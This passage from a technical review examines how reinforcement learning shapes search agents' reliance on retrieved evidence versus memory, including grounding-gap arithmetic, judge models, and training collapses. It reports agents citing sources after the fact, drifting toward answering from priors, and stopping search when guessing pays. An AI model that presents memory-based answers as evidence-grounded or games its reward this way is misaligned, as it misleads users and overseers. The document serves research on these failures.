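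Liu and colleagues checked their matcher for that second kind of error by running it on the supporting documents that annotators had marked for 90,447 HotpotQA training questions, where a perfect matcher would always find the answer. It missed 3,269 answers (3.61%), nearly all of them "yes" or "no". Among the other 84,966 questions, it missed 34 (0.040%), all because of formatting quirks such as unusual spaces.

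The audit measures how often the matcher finds an answer that is there (recall), but not how often a match is real evidence (precision). The matcher ignores capitalization and accepts matches inside longer words, so "Rome" matches a page about someone called Jerome. Of the 169,615 training questions, 15.7% have an accepted answer of four characters or fewer, and 9.6% have one that is only a number. A short number can turn up in almost any passage, inside a date or a population figure. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoided this by matching only whole words when they looked for entity names in queries.

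The matcher also works less well on questions that compare two things, because the documents may give two people's birth dates without stating who is older. Liu and colleagues partly attribute the low grounded share on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark with many such questions, to yes-or-no and comparison answers. A trained 3-billion-parameter agent had a grounded share of 55.1% there, compared with 97.4% on Natural Questions. A low share can therefore reflect the type of question as much as the agent.

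These measures count an answer as correct if it contains an accepted answer, so they are more lenient than exact match. Before training, the agent's exact-match score on Natural Questions was 16.2%, yet 36.4% of its rollouts counted as correct with a hit.

The average grounded share over several benchmarks also depends on the order of the arithmetic. The published figure of 76.9% for the trained agent comes from multiplying the average hit rate by the average accuracy given a hit, then dividing by average accuracy. Calculating the supported-and-correct rate for each of the seven benchmarks before averaging gives about 82%. The grounded share also changes during training, so comparisons between checkpoints need the same questions and arithmetic.

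### Asking another model to judge

A judge model can take meaning into account, for example by treating two birth dates as evidence of who is older. Guo and colleagues used one to classify whole rollouts. They first collected passages that support each reference answer, using the datasets' annotations where these existed. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracted the passages and people checked every one. GPT-5.5 then received the question, the retrieved evidence, the agent's trace and its final answer, and labelled the rollout either evidence-driven or prior-driven, with a brief explanation.

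On the test sets, the judge labelled 29.9% of rollouts as evidence-driven for an agent trained with IGPO, which rewards information gain, and 41.9% for the paper's own agent. Among correct answers, the shares were 59.4% and 70.2%.

The manual check covered the passages, but Guo and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's labels and human labels, so the judge's error rate is unknown. The judge's instructions could also lead to inconsistent labels. A rollout counts as evidence-driven if the agent used retrieved information to "verify" its answer, but as prior-driven if the evidence only confirmed an existing hypothesis. If an agent suspects the answer is Malmö, searches, and finds a page that confirms it, the rollout fits both descriptions, and the judge has no third option.

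The judge may also tend to count an answer misread from a page as reliance on memory, because the protocol starts from passages that support the reference answer. The reported rates give some reason to suspect this. If between 40% and 46% of the IGPO agent's answers were correct, which is roughly what its F1 scores suggest, then the judge labelled only about 5% to 10% of its wrong answers as evidence-driven. Yet agents do take wrong answers from pages, as the one that named the wrong film's screenwriter probably did.

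A judge also sees only what the agent wrote, so it can miss a firm belief that the agent never mentions. It might also mistake a tentative guess for a firm belief, if the agent states the guess in its first turn but then reads the page carefully and is ready to revise it.

Other judges check support claim by claim. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) split each agent's response into single claims and used a model to label whether each one was supported. With GPT-6 Luna, every claim was supported in 65.3% of responses to 60 questions from Natural Questions. In each experiment, the model family that wrote the answers also checked them. A checker with the same memories as the writer may accept a claim because it sounds right, much as GPT-4o graded answers by its own knowledge in the toothache example. Even a perfect check of this kind would show only that the evidence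 supports a claim, not that the claim came from the evidence.

A fact swap could supply the missing validation of the judge's labels. Researchers could use swaps to determine whether the page controlled the answer in each rollout, then give the judge the original traces and count how often its labels match the swap results.

### Reading the citations

An agent's own citation may not show where its answer came from, because in many formats the citation comes after the statement. A model writes from left to right, so by the time the agent writes a document number, the words "died in Malmö" are already in its context. It only has to find a passage that mentions Malmö and Lindqvist, which it can do equally well whether it got "Malmö" from the passage or from memory.

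The post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues describe can arise this way. They found that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan later found a lower rate among trained search agents, but they used different models and questions, so the lower rate isn't evidence of a trend.

Making the agent cite a passage before it answers doesn't show that the answer came from the evidence. If the agent already favours Malmö, it can pick a passage that supports Malmö and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

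Citations can also omit a source that mattered. The paragraph that named Linda Lingle gave the agent the search term it needed but doesn't state her party, so an agent could reasonably leave that paragraph out of its citations. Someone who deleted only the cited page and reran the last step wouldn't learn that the run also depended on the earlier paragraph.

Citations are useful for choosing which page to edit first. If the agent cites the museum page, a researcher can start by editing that page. If the agent still answers "Malmö" and still cites the page after the edit, its citation was unfaithful.

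### Reading internal signals

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look inside the network for signs of where an answer came from. *ReDeEP* (2024), which detects unsupported statements in answers based on retrieved text, combines two scores. One measures how closely the generated words match the parts of the documents that certain attention heads weighted most. The other measures how much the feed-forward layers change the probabilities of the next token. These layers process each position in the text separately and seem to hold much of what a model knows. ReDeEP treats a statement as a likely hallucination if the feed-forward layers contribute a lot and the documents contribute little.

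*LUMINA* (2025) keeps this two-part design but measures document use by how much the model's output distribution shifts when the context changes. This makes it more similar to the log-likelihood ratios discussed earlier, such as EALR.

These detectors learn or tune their thresholds on answers that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. A correct answer from memory that matches the document counts as supported, so good performance on these labels doesn't show that a detector can identify an answer's source. The activity is ambiguous too, because feed-forward layers also help a model understand a passage it is reading, and attention heads can change roles from one prompt to the next.

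Internal scores take fairly little compute once the detector exists. ReDeEP can compute its scores from the pass that produces the answer, while LUMINA also has to run the model on a changed context. Internal scores could help researchers choose which of a million rollouts to rerun. But they are the weakest of these tests as evidence about a single answer, at least until someone checks them against fact swaps.

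### Combining closed-book runs with fact swaps

A closed-book run shows whether the agent needed the document, and a fact swap shows whether it would follow the document. Neither result determines the other, so the most informative diagnosis uses both tests. The table applies both to the 30 invented rollouts that had a hit and a correct answer. The last column breaks down the 18 that followed the swap and the 12 that did not.

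| Closed-book answers | Answer after the fact swap | Diagnosis | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually wrong | The invented value | Evidence-grounded: the document supplied the answer | 12 |
| Usually correct | The original answer | Prior-based: the agent kept to its memory | 10 |
| Usually correct | The invented value | Either source is enough | 6 |
| Usually wrong | The original answer | Unclear: look for an unedited page, an incoherent edit, a lucky guess or too few closed-book runs | 2 |

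In the six rollouts where either source is enough, there is no good way to say which one caused the answer. The agent would still have said "Malmö" without the page, but it would have said "Tarnholm" if the page had said that instead. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two causes are present and each would have produced the result alone. Under the strict definition, these answers are prior-based because the agent would have given them without the page. Yet the agent is not ignoring its documents, since it would change its answer if they reported something different.

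Whether to count these cases depends on what a researcher wants to know. To learn how many correct answers needed the documents, the researcher would leave them out and get 12 of 40, or 30%. To learn how often the agent would follow a corrected page, the researcher would include them and get 18 of 40, or 45%.

Repeating the runs can give probabilities instead of the labels. If the agent answers "Malmö" in 60% of closed-book runs and in 95% of runs with the original page, the page raised the probability by 35 percentage points. If the agent also gives the invented town in 90% of runs with the swapped page, it nearly always follows the page, even though it usually answers "Malmö" without one.

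## Why can training on correct answers weaken the use of evidence?

Testing whether one answer came from the evidence takes several extra runs. Researchers can do this for a sample of rollouts, but it is hardly practical for every rollout in a training run. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent that produced 2,560 rollouts at every step, or about 2.3 million in 900 steps. The Search-R1 reward only requires checking once per rollout whether the final answer matches the reference.

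An agent can learn to search well when it is rewarded only for correct answers. But it gets the same reward whether it remembered the answer or read it in a document, so under some conditions training can make it rely less on what it finds.

### The same reward for reading and remembering

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026) describes three kinds of correct rollout that earn the same outcome reward. The agent may answer directly from memory, take the answer from a document, or search unnecessarily and then answer from memory. If all three occur in the same group, they get the same advantage.

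Rewarding correct answers strengthens whichever approach is right more often, whether that is reading documents or relying on memory. Suppose an agent sometimes reads its documents and sometimes ignores them. If it is right 80% of the time when it reads and 30% of the time when it relies on memory, reading gets more reward on average, so training strengthens it. If the figures are 60% for reading and 80% for memory, training strengthens memory. If both are 80%, training has no consistent effect, and the balance can shift by chance.

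The effect therefore depends on how much the documents improve accuracy on the training questions, and they often improve it a lot. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered only 14% of held-out questions from Natural Questions correctly without retrieval. Liu and colleagues reported that the same model scored 47.2% on that benchmark with search after Search-R1 training. Training accounts for some of the difference, but there is clearly room for the reward to favour reading the documents.

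On other training questions, the agent can earn the reward only by answering from memory. Zhao and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia lacked the documents needed for some questions. Their agent answered 866 of these correctly in some rollouts but not all. Most of those correct answers probably came from memory, so training on these questions rewards the agent for recalling an answer when its search fails to find one.

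An agent that keeps searching also risks running out of turns, which an agent that guesses early avoids. The agent that looked for the castle in Jane Siberry's birthplace ran out of turns just as the answer appeared, so it earned nothing for its answer.

### The grounding-gap identity

Liu and colleagues express part of this incentive as an equation. Take n rollouts on one question, and let p be the share with a hit. Call the accuracy of the rollouts with a hit a₁ and the accuracy of the others a₀. The difference, Δ = a₁ − a₀, is the grounding gap. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean μ, divided by the standard deviation σ. The derivation takes three lines:

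1. There are np rollouts with a hit, and their average reward is a₁, so their advantages add up to np(a₁ − μ)/σ.
2. The group mean is a weighted average of the two accuracies: μ = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀.
3. Therefore a₁ − μ = (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀) = (1 − p)Δ, and substituting this into the first line gives

   total advantage of the rollouts with a hit = n × p(1 − p) × Δ / σ

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the total for rollouts without a hit is the negative of the total for rollouts with a hit. The identity holds only if the group includes rollouts with and without a hit, and both correct and wrong answers.

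Suppose five of ten rollouts have a hit, and three of those five are correct. The table shows what happens as more of the other five answer correctly from memory.

| Correct without a hit | Δ | σ | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Total for the five with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.458 | +1.53 | −0.65 | +3.27 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
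| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.490 | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | −0.2 | 0.458 | +0.65 | −1.53 | −1.09 |

The five rollouts with a hit are the same in every row. They gain 1.0 in total when two of the other rollouts are correct, but lose 1.09 when four are correct from memory, although the agent searched and read equally well in both cases.

Poor reading has the same effect as good memory. If two of the five rollouts without a hit are correct, but only one of the five with a hit is, Δ is again −0.2 and the total is again −1.09. A negative total therefore doesn't show that the model's memory is good, because the agent may be misusing the pages it finds.

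Even in the last row, the three correct rollouts with a hit each have an advantage of +0.65, so training reinforces them. The loss comes from the two wrong rollouts with a hit, which have an advantage of −1.53 each. Training discourages everything the agent wrote in them, including the queries that found the right page. Liu and colleagues estimated how common this is from sampled rollouts at four points in training. Before training, 51% of the tokens in searches up to and including the first hit were in rollouts that ended without a correct answer. After 900 steps, the share was 38%.

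They also counted tokens in correct rollouts that training would reinforce even though the tokens did not help find the answer in a document. These were tokens in searches after the first hit and all the agent's tokens in rollouts without a hit. Their share rose from 33% before training to 40% after 900 steps.

#### From finding to reading

The identity is arithmetic and holds for any yes-or-no property of a rollout, so "based its answer on the page" can replace "had a hit".

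Suppose all ten rollouts retrieve the right page. Five read it, but only three of those answer correctly because the page is confusing. The other five ignore it, and four of them answer correctly from memory. The rollouts that used the evidence again lose 1.09 in total. In this case, training favours ignoring a page the agent has already found, and a measure based on hits would not show any change.

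#### A bonus for finding the answer

Rewarding the agent separately for retrieving the right answer did not reliably improve accuracy when Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They added 0.1 to the reward when the agent's answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the right one and the rollout followed the required format. Averaged over seven benchmarks, accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, by 0.010 to 0.049, and rose by 0.003 in the fourth.

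They conclude that the outcome reward already encourages good queries. Another possible reason is that the bonus applied only to wrong answers, so a correct answer from memory still earned as much as one from a page. In the last row of the table, giving 0.1 to each of the two wrong rollouts with a hit would change the total only from −1.09 to −0.93. The experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show whether the bonus changed how often the agents relied on their documents.

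#### What the identity leaves out

The identity adds up one number per rollout, but training adjusts the probability of individual tokens, and the total over rollouts can have the opposite sign from the total over tokens. Suppose that in the last row each correct rollout with a hit contains 400 tokens written by the agent, and each wrong one contains 100. If the loss weights every token equally, those tokens' advantages add up to about +480, although the total over rollouts is −1.09.

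Even the total advantage over tokens would not determine what the agent learns, because the effect of each token also depends on the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters must change to make that token more likely. For example, a query the agent already writes nearly every time can't become much more likely. Liu and colleagues state that their result concerns total advantages, not the full gradient.

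Many groups also contribute nothing because their rewards don't vary. By the end of Search-R1 training, this was true of about 75% of the groups in the 3-billion-parameter run. The identity applies only to the remaining 25%, and training may affect the agent's behavior on other questions only indirectly.

### Did the grounded share fall?

Liu and colleagues compared the grounded share, the fraction of correct answers that came with a hit, before and after Search-R1 training for Qwen2.5-3B and the larger, newer Qwen3-30B-A3B.

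| Benchmark | 3B before | 3B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 89.3% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| TriviaQA | 86.1% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| PopQA | 88.0% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| HotpotQA | 76.8% | 79.3% | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.7% | 55.1% | 74.5% | 78.4% |
| MuSiQue | 88.3% | 71.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Bamboogle | 84.0% | 42.9% | 86.2% | 93.2% |

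The smaller model's grounded share fell sharply on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, two sets of multi-step questions, and rose on the other five benchmarks. The model's exact-match accuracy rose on all seven, from an average of 14.0% to 37.4%. Some of that gain probably came from better answer formatting. If any response containing an accepted answer counts as correct, as it does in the grounded share, average accuracy rose only from about 32% to 39%.

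Bamboogle has just 125 questions, so it is possible to work out the numbers behind its percentages.

| Bamboogle, 3B model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a hit | 44 | 24 |
| Correct with a hit | 21 | 15 |
| Questions without a hit | 81 | 101 |
| Correct without a hit | 4 | 20 |

Correct answers rose from 25 to 35, but those with a hit fell from 21 to 15. The drop in the share of correct answers with a hit looks too large to be due to chance in which questions the benchmark includes. But it comes from a single training run, and another might have ended differently.

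The agent's main problem on Bamboogle was finding the evidence. Its accuracy when it retrieved a page containing the answer rose from 48% to 63%, so it doesn't seem to have become worse at using such pages. But it found far fewer of them and gave more correct answers without them. Some of those correct answers may still have depended on documents from earlier steps of the question.

On MuSiQue, correct answers with a hit rose slightly, from 9.1% to 9.9% of all questions. Correct answers without a hit rose faster, from about 1.2% to 3.9%, so the share of correct answers that had a hit fell.

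#### The average and the larger model

The decline was not general, and the smaller model's average over the seven benchmarks gives no clear evidence of a change in either direction. The average rose from 75.0% to 76.9% by Liu and colleagues' calculation, but the plain mean of the seven shares in the table fell from 79.9% to 77.1%. Another Search-R1 run, with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, ended at 74.4% by Liu and colleagues' calculation, just below the starting point.

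The larger model's average share rose from 89.3% to 92.3%, with increases on every benchmark. It also knew more to begin with, so if a good memory were enough to make an agent stop using its documents, this model should have been especially likely to do so. Liu and colleagues trained it with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, so the two runs differ in more than model size. But GSPO uses the same within-group advantages as GRPO, so the identity applies to both runs.

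#### Does the identity explain the decline?

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop on Bamboogle and MuSiQue to how GRPO assigns credit. Their results are consistent with this explanation but also give reasons to doubt it.

The identity describes the training questions, which came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The smaller model's grounded share rose on test questions from these two datasets and fell only on benchmarks the agent had not trained on. The explanation therefore works only if the agent learned a habit in training that lowered the grounded share mainly on those other benchmarks.

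Correct answers without a hit, the kind that would shrink the grounding gap, also made up only 2% to 3% of all rollouts in the training logs. They could still matter if they were concentrated in a few groups, but Liu and colleagues report no measurements of Δ during training that would show whether they did.

Before training, the agent correctly answered 47.7% of Bamboogle questions with a hit and 4.9% of those without, a gap of 42.8 points. After training, the figures were 62.5% and 19.8%, a gap of 42.7 points. On MuSiQue, the gap grew from about 34 to 40 points. The gap therefore showed no sign of shrinking where the grounded share fell most. This comparison is rough and can't rule out the proposed mechanism, because it compares different questions, whereas Δ compares rollouts on the same question.

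The evidence therefore supports the identity better as an account of what can happen than of what happened in this run. Liu and colleagues also propose a correction that credits searching and answering separately, and its results are relevant to choosing a remedy.

### The judged rate of prior-based answers

Guo and colleagues looked for a similar change with a different measure. They had GPT-5.5 classify rollouts on validation questions as evidence-driven or prior-driven during training with IGPO, which rewards turns for making the correct answer more likely. The share judged prior-driven rose as training progressed. It also rose among correct answers alone, so an increase in wrong answers can't explain the whole trend.

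IGPO gives the agent feedback at every turn, whereas Search-R1 rewards only the end result. But IGPO can also reward a turn in which the agent only writes down a lucky guess, which can encourage guessing on questions where the model's memory is right often enough. More frequent feedback doesn't remove the incentive to guess if it measures only progress towards the correct answer.

The judge's error rate is unknown, and the rise may also reflect a change in how the agent writes. If training taught the agent to state its guess before searching, the judge would probably label more rollouts prior-driven, even if the agent would still change its answer after reading a page that contradicted it. Closed-book runs and fact swaps at several points in training could distinguish a change in writing from a change in how much the agent relies on retrieved evidence.

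Guo and colleagues also examined agents trained on the outcome reward alone. The judge found that the agent's reasoning depended on evidence supporting the reference answer in 18.6% of rollouts for the 3-billion-parameter model and 21.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These rates are low, but they do not show that outcome training reduced the use of evidence without figures for the untrained models to compare them with.

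### Training with a broken search engine

A more direct test of the incentive is to make searching useless and see whether the agent stops. Jin, Yoon and colleagues found that agents trained with a search engine that returned random noise learned to avoid searching altogether. Agents trained with a weak but working engine, which matched documents by keywords, searched often but less efficiently.

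In a May 2026 blog post, a researcher extended this test by comparing two broken search engines. One returned three random documents for every query, and the other returned nothing. Neither gave the agent any evidence, but only the random documents could mislead it. The researcher predicted that the agents would stop searching only if searching reduced their reward.

The runs trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the other algorithm tried in Search-R1. PPO compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. Unlike the "Base" models, the "Instruct" models had already had instruction training.

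| Model and training | Search results | Searches per question during training |
|---|---|---|
| Base, three runs | Random documents | Fell from about 1.1 to zero within about 150 steps |
| Base, Natural Questions, PPO | Empty | Rose from about 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Base, HotpotQA, PPO and GRPO | Empty | Stayed near 1.0 |
| Instruct, Natural Questions, PPO | Empty | Rose to 4.5 before the run broke down |
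| Instruct, Natural Questions, GRPO | Empty | Stayed near 1.0 until the run broke down |

As predicted, the agents stopped searching when it was likely to make their answers wrong, but kept searching when it was only useless. The reward did not penalize searches, so an agent that made four useless queries and then answered correctly received the same reward as one that answered immediately. In an application where every query costs money, the agents trained on empty results would have kept spending money on useless searches.

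An agent that ignored everything it retrieved would have lost no accuracy to random passages, so it would have had little reason to stop searching. Searches used up turns in both conditions, but only the runs with random documents showed the rapid early decline in searching. This suggests that retrieved text at first affected the agents' answers, and that training removed the harm by teaching the agents to stop searching.

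But the experiment counted searches and did not measure whether agents read the results. Neither broken engine supplied relevant documents, so we can't tell from these runs whether an agent would have used a good page or fallen back on memory. A high search count also doesn't show that an agent depends on the results, since agents searched often even when the results were empty. An agent with a working search engine could keep searching at the same rate while paying less and less attention to the results.

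The same researcher's runs with a working search engine show that a search habit learned on one kind of question can carry over to others. On all six benchmarks tested, including those with simple questions, agents trained on HotpotQA searched 0.13 to 0.30 more times per question than agents trained on Natural Questions, averaged over eight model variants. One Instruct model trained with GRPO on Natural Questions searched once per question on average, whether the question needed one step or several.

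A habit like that could contribute to a decline such as the one on Bamboogle. An agent that searches too little on multi-step questions will often miss the page with the final answer and have to guess it or recall it from memory. Its grounded share would then fall even if it used every page it found.

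## How does this differ from a training run that breaks down?

An agent that relies more and more on memory can keep searching, writing fluently and earning rewards. In other training failures, the agent may stop searching, write the same reasoning for every question or produce gibberish. A chart of reward or entropy often isn't enough to distinguish these failures, and several can occur in the same run. They differ in what changes inside the model and in what its traces contain.

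### The agent stops searching

In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents that share one 4-billion-parameter model. A Leader splits the question into subtasks, Searchers look these up and write reports, and an Answerer answers from the reports the Leader selects. In the full method, a previously trained model guides the Searchers token by token. In one comparison run, the Searchers learned only from whether the final answer was correct. The researchers tested that run every 100 steps on the same 1,000 questions.

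| Step | Runs without any search | Runs with a final answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

Exact match fell by only about four points between steps 300 and 400, but half of the runs at step 300 gave no answer and scored zero. Among runs that did answer, accuracy fell from about 52% to 22%. Some of that drop may be because the runs that answered at step 300 had easier questions.

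The team also made no searches in 20,000 test runs, yet 99.5% of those runs still contained reports. With nothing retrieved, the Searchers could only write these reports from the question and the model's memory. The evidence the Answerer appeared to be using therefore came from the same parameters as its own guesses, so its answers were certainly prior-based.

The team averaged 17.8% accuracy over seven benchmarks, down from 28.6% before training. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, it scored 27.6% without searching, while the untrained team scored 22.6% with search. That benchmark has many yes-or-no and comparison questions, on which a guess is often right.

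The search engine worked normally here, unlike in the runs where random documents drove agents to stop searching. Sun and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the set-up may have favoured guessing. During training, the Answerer submitted five candidate answers, and the team counted as correct if any matched. An agent that guesses from memory without strongly favouring one answer is much more likely to be right with five tries than with one. Skipping the search may also have helped runs finish within the step limit.

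The Leader did receive a small bonus for search activity. But once no run in a group searches, every run's bonus is zero, so the bonus can't give any of them an advantage or bring searching back.

### Correct responses become less likely

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied a breakdown that is common when researchers train Search-R1 agents with GRPO. The reward rises for a while and then falls to zero. They attribute this to lazy likelihood displacement, in which training fails to make correct responses more likely, or even makes them less likely. For each action in a correct rollout, they calculate

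Δ = log p(action after training) − log p(action before training)

with the same question, earlier actions and search results in context. Displacement occurs when the sum of Δ over the rollout is at most a small constant, or is negative. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already described the effect in models trained without tools.

Training can lower the probability of a rewarded response that shares text with wrong ones. Suppose one of five rollouts is correct, so its advantage is +2 and each wrong rollout's is −0.5. If all five begin with the same sensible query, these advantages cancel, and the update hardly changes the query's probability. But if the wrong rollouts influence the update more than the correct one does, the query becomes less likely.

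Wrong rollouts have more influence when they contain unlikely tokens. The size of a token's effect depends on how far its probability is from 1, which is 0.10 for a token with a probability of 0.90 and 0.95 for one with a probability of 0.05. The effect also spreads to correct rollouts when the model represents them internally similarly to the wrong ones.

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, two rollouts on the winner of a 2015 rugby league final issued nearly the same query and retrieved nearly the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys". The other answered "North Queensland", which didn't match the reference answer, so training penalised every token in that rollout, including its good query. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that returned the same documents as a search in a correct response.

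Their main example, a run on Natural Questions, went through three phases:

1. At first, the likelihood of correct responses barely changed, although the reward was rising.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood fell slowly. The reward kept rising and the gradients stayed stable.
3. After step 120, the likelihood fell sharply and the gradients grew until the run collapsed.

The last phase is a feedback loop. As good responses become less likely, the agent samples stranger ones. These are often wrong and contain unlikely tokens, so penalising them makes good responses even less likely. To check for this, Deng and colleagues applied a single training update to one question at a time, starting from the same model each time. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

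Correct and incorrect responses can both lose probability when that probability shifts to text that appeared in none of the sampled rollouts. As the distribution spreads out, entropy rises, slowly at first and then steeply. The frequency of valid searches and the length of responses stayed nearly constant during this rise, so a chart of search counts would not have shown the problem.

The proposed fix adds a penalty to the loss whenever a token in a rollout with a positive or zero advantage becomes less likely:

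penalty = max(0, log p(token before the update) − log p(token after the update))

The penalty applies only if the whole action has become less likely, and it has a weight of 0.1. With this penalty, average accuracy rose by a relative 45.2% at most for the 3-billion-parameter models and 37.1% for the 7-billion-parameter ones. In a separate comparison in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the method prevented collapse in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a small Llama model, but produced no usable version of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

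A stable run doesn't necessarily search well, either. With the penalty, one 3-billion-parameter model searched exactly once per question. When Deng and colleagues exempted the final answer from the penalty, the model averaged more than two searches per question.

Likelihood displacement differs from ignoring documents. In the earlier example, a 50-token action has a log-probability of −20 when the model can see the search results and −45 when it can't, so its EALR is 0.5. If training lowers these values to −60 and −85, the action becomes far less likely but depends on the results as much as before. If both values are instead −20, the action is as likely as it was originally but no longer depends on the results. Nobody has tracked EALR through a likelihood collapse, so the gap between the two values might also shrink during one.

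### The update signal vanishes

In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues explain similar breakdowns by a loss of useful updates. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the model changes after it has written them. The importance ratio measures this change for each token:

r = p(token under the current model) / p(token under the model that wrote it)

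The ratio r starts at 1. For a token in a correct rollout, the update's strength is proportional to the advantage times r. If the token's probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.005, r is 0.01, so the update that should restore it has only 1% of its normal strength. GRPO's clipping rule limits how far an update can raise a rewarded token's probability, but it doesn't strengthen the update for a token whose probability has already fallen.

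In Li and colleagues' Search-R1 run, the importance sampling ratios stayed near 1 early on and then dropped sharply. Entropy rose substantially and later collapsed. The reward rose at first, then fell as the ratios became unstable. Li and colleagues call this importance sampling distribution drift.

The formal argument defines drift by the product of all the ratios in a rollout, but GRPO uses each token's ratio separately. If 100 tokens each have a ratio of 0.95, their product is about 0.006, yet each token's update loses only 5% of its strength. The next batch also comes from the updated model, which normally brings the ratios back to 1. Vanishing updates could therefore slow recovery within a batch, but they don't fully explain why a run never recovers.

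Deng and colleagues report exploding gradients, while Li and colleagues describe vanishing ones. Both could be right if updates become weak for good tokens and very large for others.

The two remedies are also much more alike than the explanations. Li and colleagues penalise a token in a correct rollout when the token's ratio falls below 1. Deng and colleagues use the same penalty formula for such tokens, and both papers give it a weight of 0.1. Deng and colleagues differ mainly in including rollouts with zero advantage and leaving out actions that became more likely overall. The success of either method is therefore weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

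Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 44.2% exact match, 10.6 points above the published Search-R1 result. They also trained it with a reward for partial word overlap instead of exact match, so the penalty may not account for all of the gain.

Neither explanation implies that the agent answers from its prior. The agent may get worse at repeating a good query or writing a correct answer while still depending on what it retrieves.

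### The same reasoning for every question

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure in which an agent's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but hardly depends on the task. They call this template collapse. Let X be everything the model can see before it reasons, including the question and earlier search results, and let Z be the reasoning it then writes. The total variety of its reasoning has two parts:

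H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is the entropy of the reasoning for a given input, which is roughly what researchers track during training. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the input and the reasoning, or how much one can infer about the input from the reasoning.

An agent that ignores the question can have higher entropy than one that responds to it. Suppose an agent picks one of four stock paragraphs at random for every question. Its entropy for a given question is log 4, or 1.39 nats, and the mutual information between question and paragraph is zero. Another agent gets four equally common questions and picks at random between two paragraphs for each, with no paragraph used for more than one question. Its entropy for a given question is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the mutual information is 1.39 nats.

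To estimate mutual information in a real run, Wang and colleagues take a batch of inputs and the reasoning written for each, then calculate how likely each piece of reasoning would be under every input in the batch. This calculation needs no other model. One score is the fraction of pieces that are most likely under the input they were written for. With 64 inputs, this score would be 1/64, or 1.56%, if the reasoning did not depend on the input.

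In training, this score fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The +0.39 correlation is moderate, but it has the expected sign.

Wang and colleagues blame groups of rollouts whose rewards barely differ. These groups provide little information about which reasoning works, while other terms in the loss still act on every response. One term encourages high entropy, and another, the KL penalty, keeps the agent close to the original model. The argument is more convincing for the entropy term than for the KL penalty, because the original model's reasoning presumably did depend on the question.

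A controlled test supports the importance of reward variation. The researchers divided the training questions into quarters by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate agent on each. Success and mutual information both fell steadily from the quarter with the most variation to the one with the least. Their remedy, dropping the low-variation questions before each update, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average peak success from 67.6% to 74.5% on two grid puzzles and two mathematics tasks.

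Template collapse and ignoring documents are both losses of dependence on the input. If we split X into the retrieved documents D and everything else Q, the mutual information also splits:

I(X; Z) = I(Q; Z) + I(D; Z | Q)

In full template collapse, both parts fall to zero. In a shift to prior-based answers, only the second part has to fall, because the agent still reads the question. If an agent ignores its documents but writes about Ada Lindqvist when the question concerns her, its reasoning is easy to match to the right input among 64 with different questions, so the score could be perfect even though the documents had no effect. A test for document use would instead pair the same question with 64 different sets of results.

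The measure also leaves out the query and the final answer. An agent might always write the same sentence about needing more information, then copy the correct answer from a page. Template collapse therefore doesn't show that an agent's answers are prior-based. An agent that ignored the question when answering wouldn't be using its prior for that question either.

### Gibberish with correct answers

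The researcher who trained agents with broken search engines also published traces from a 3-billion-parameter agent, trained on HotpotQA with GRPO, in which the reasoning became incoherent but the answer was correct. When asked who Jared Kushner's father-in-law is, the agent began in ordinary English, then drifted into a mix of languages and code fragments. After four invalid attempts, it answered "Donald Trump".

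That run contained 88 responses with a correct answer and more than 30 non-Latin characters, which shows that the reward can miss the problem. When such a response scores higher than others in its group, training reinforces the gibberish along with the correct answer. Without the total number of responses, we can't calculate how often this happened.

A model can still answer correctly after a page of nonsense because the question and any retrieved passages remain in its context. It may also continue to assign a high probability to a famous fact. In the Kushner example, the answer most likely came from memory. In another trace, the agent had to choose which of two magazines was a progressive quarterly, so even a blind guess would be right half the time.

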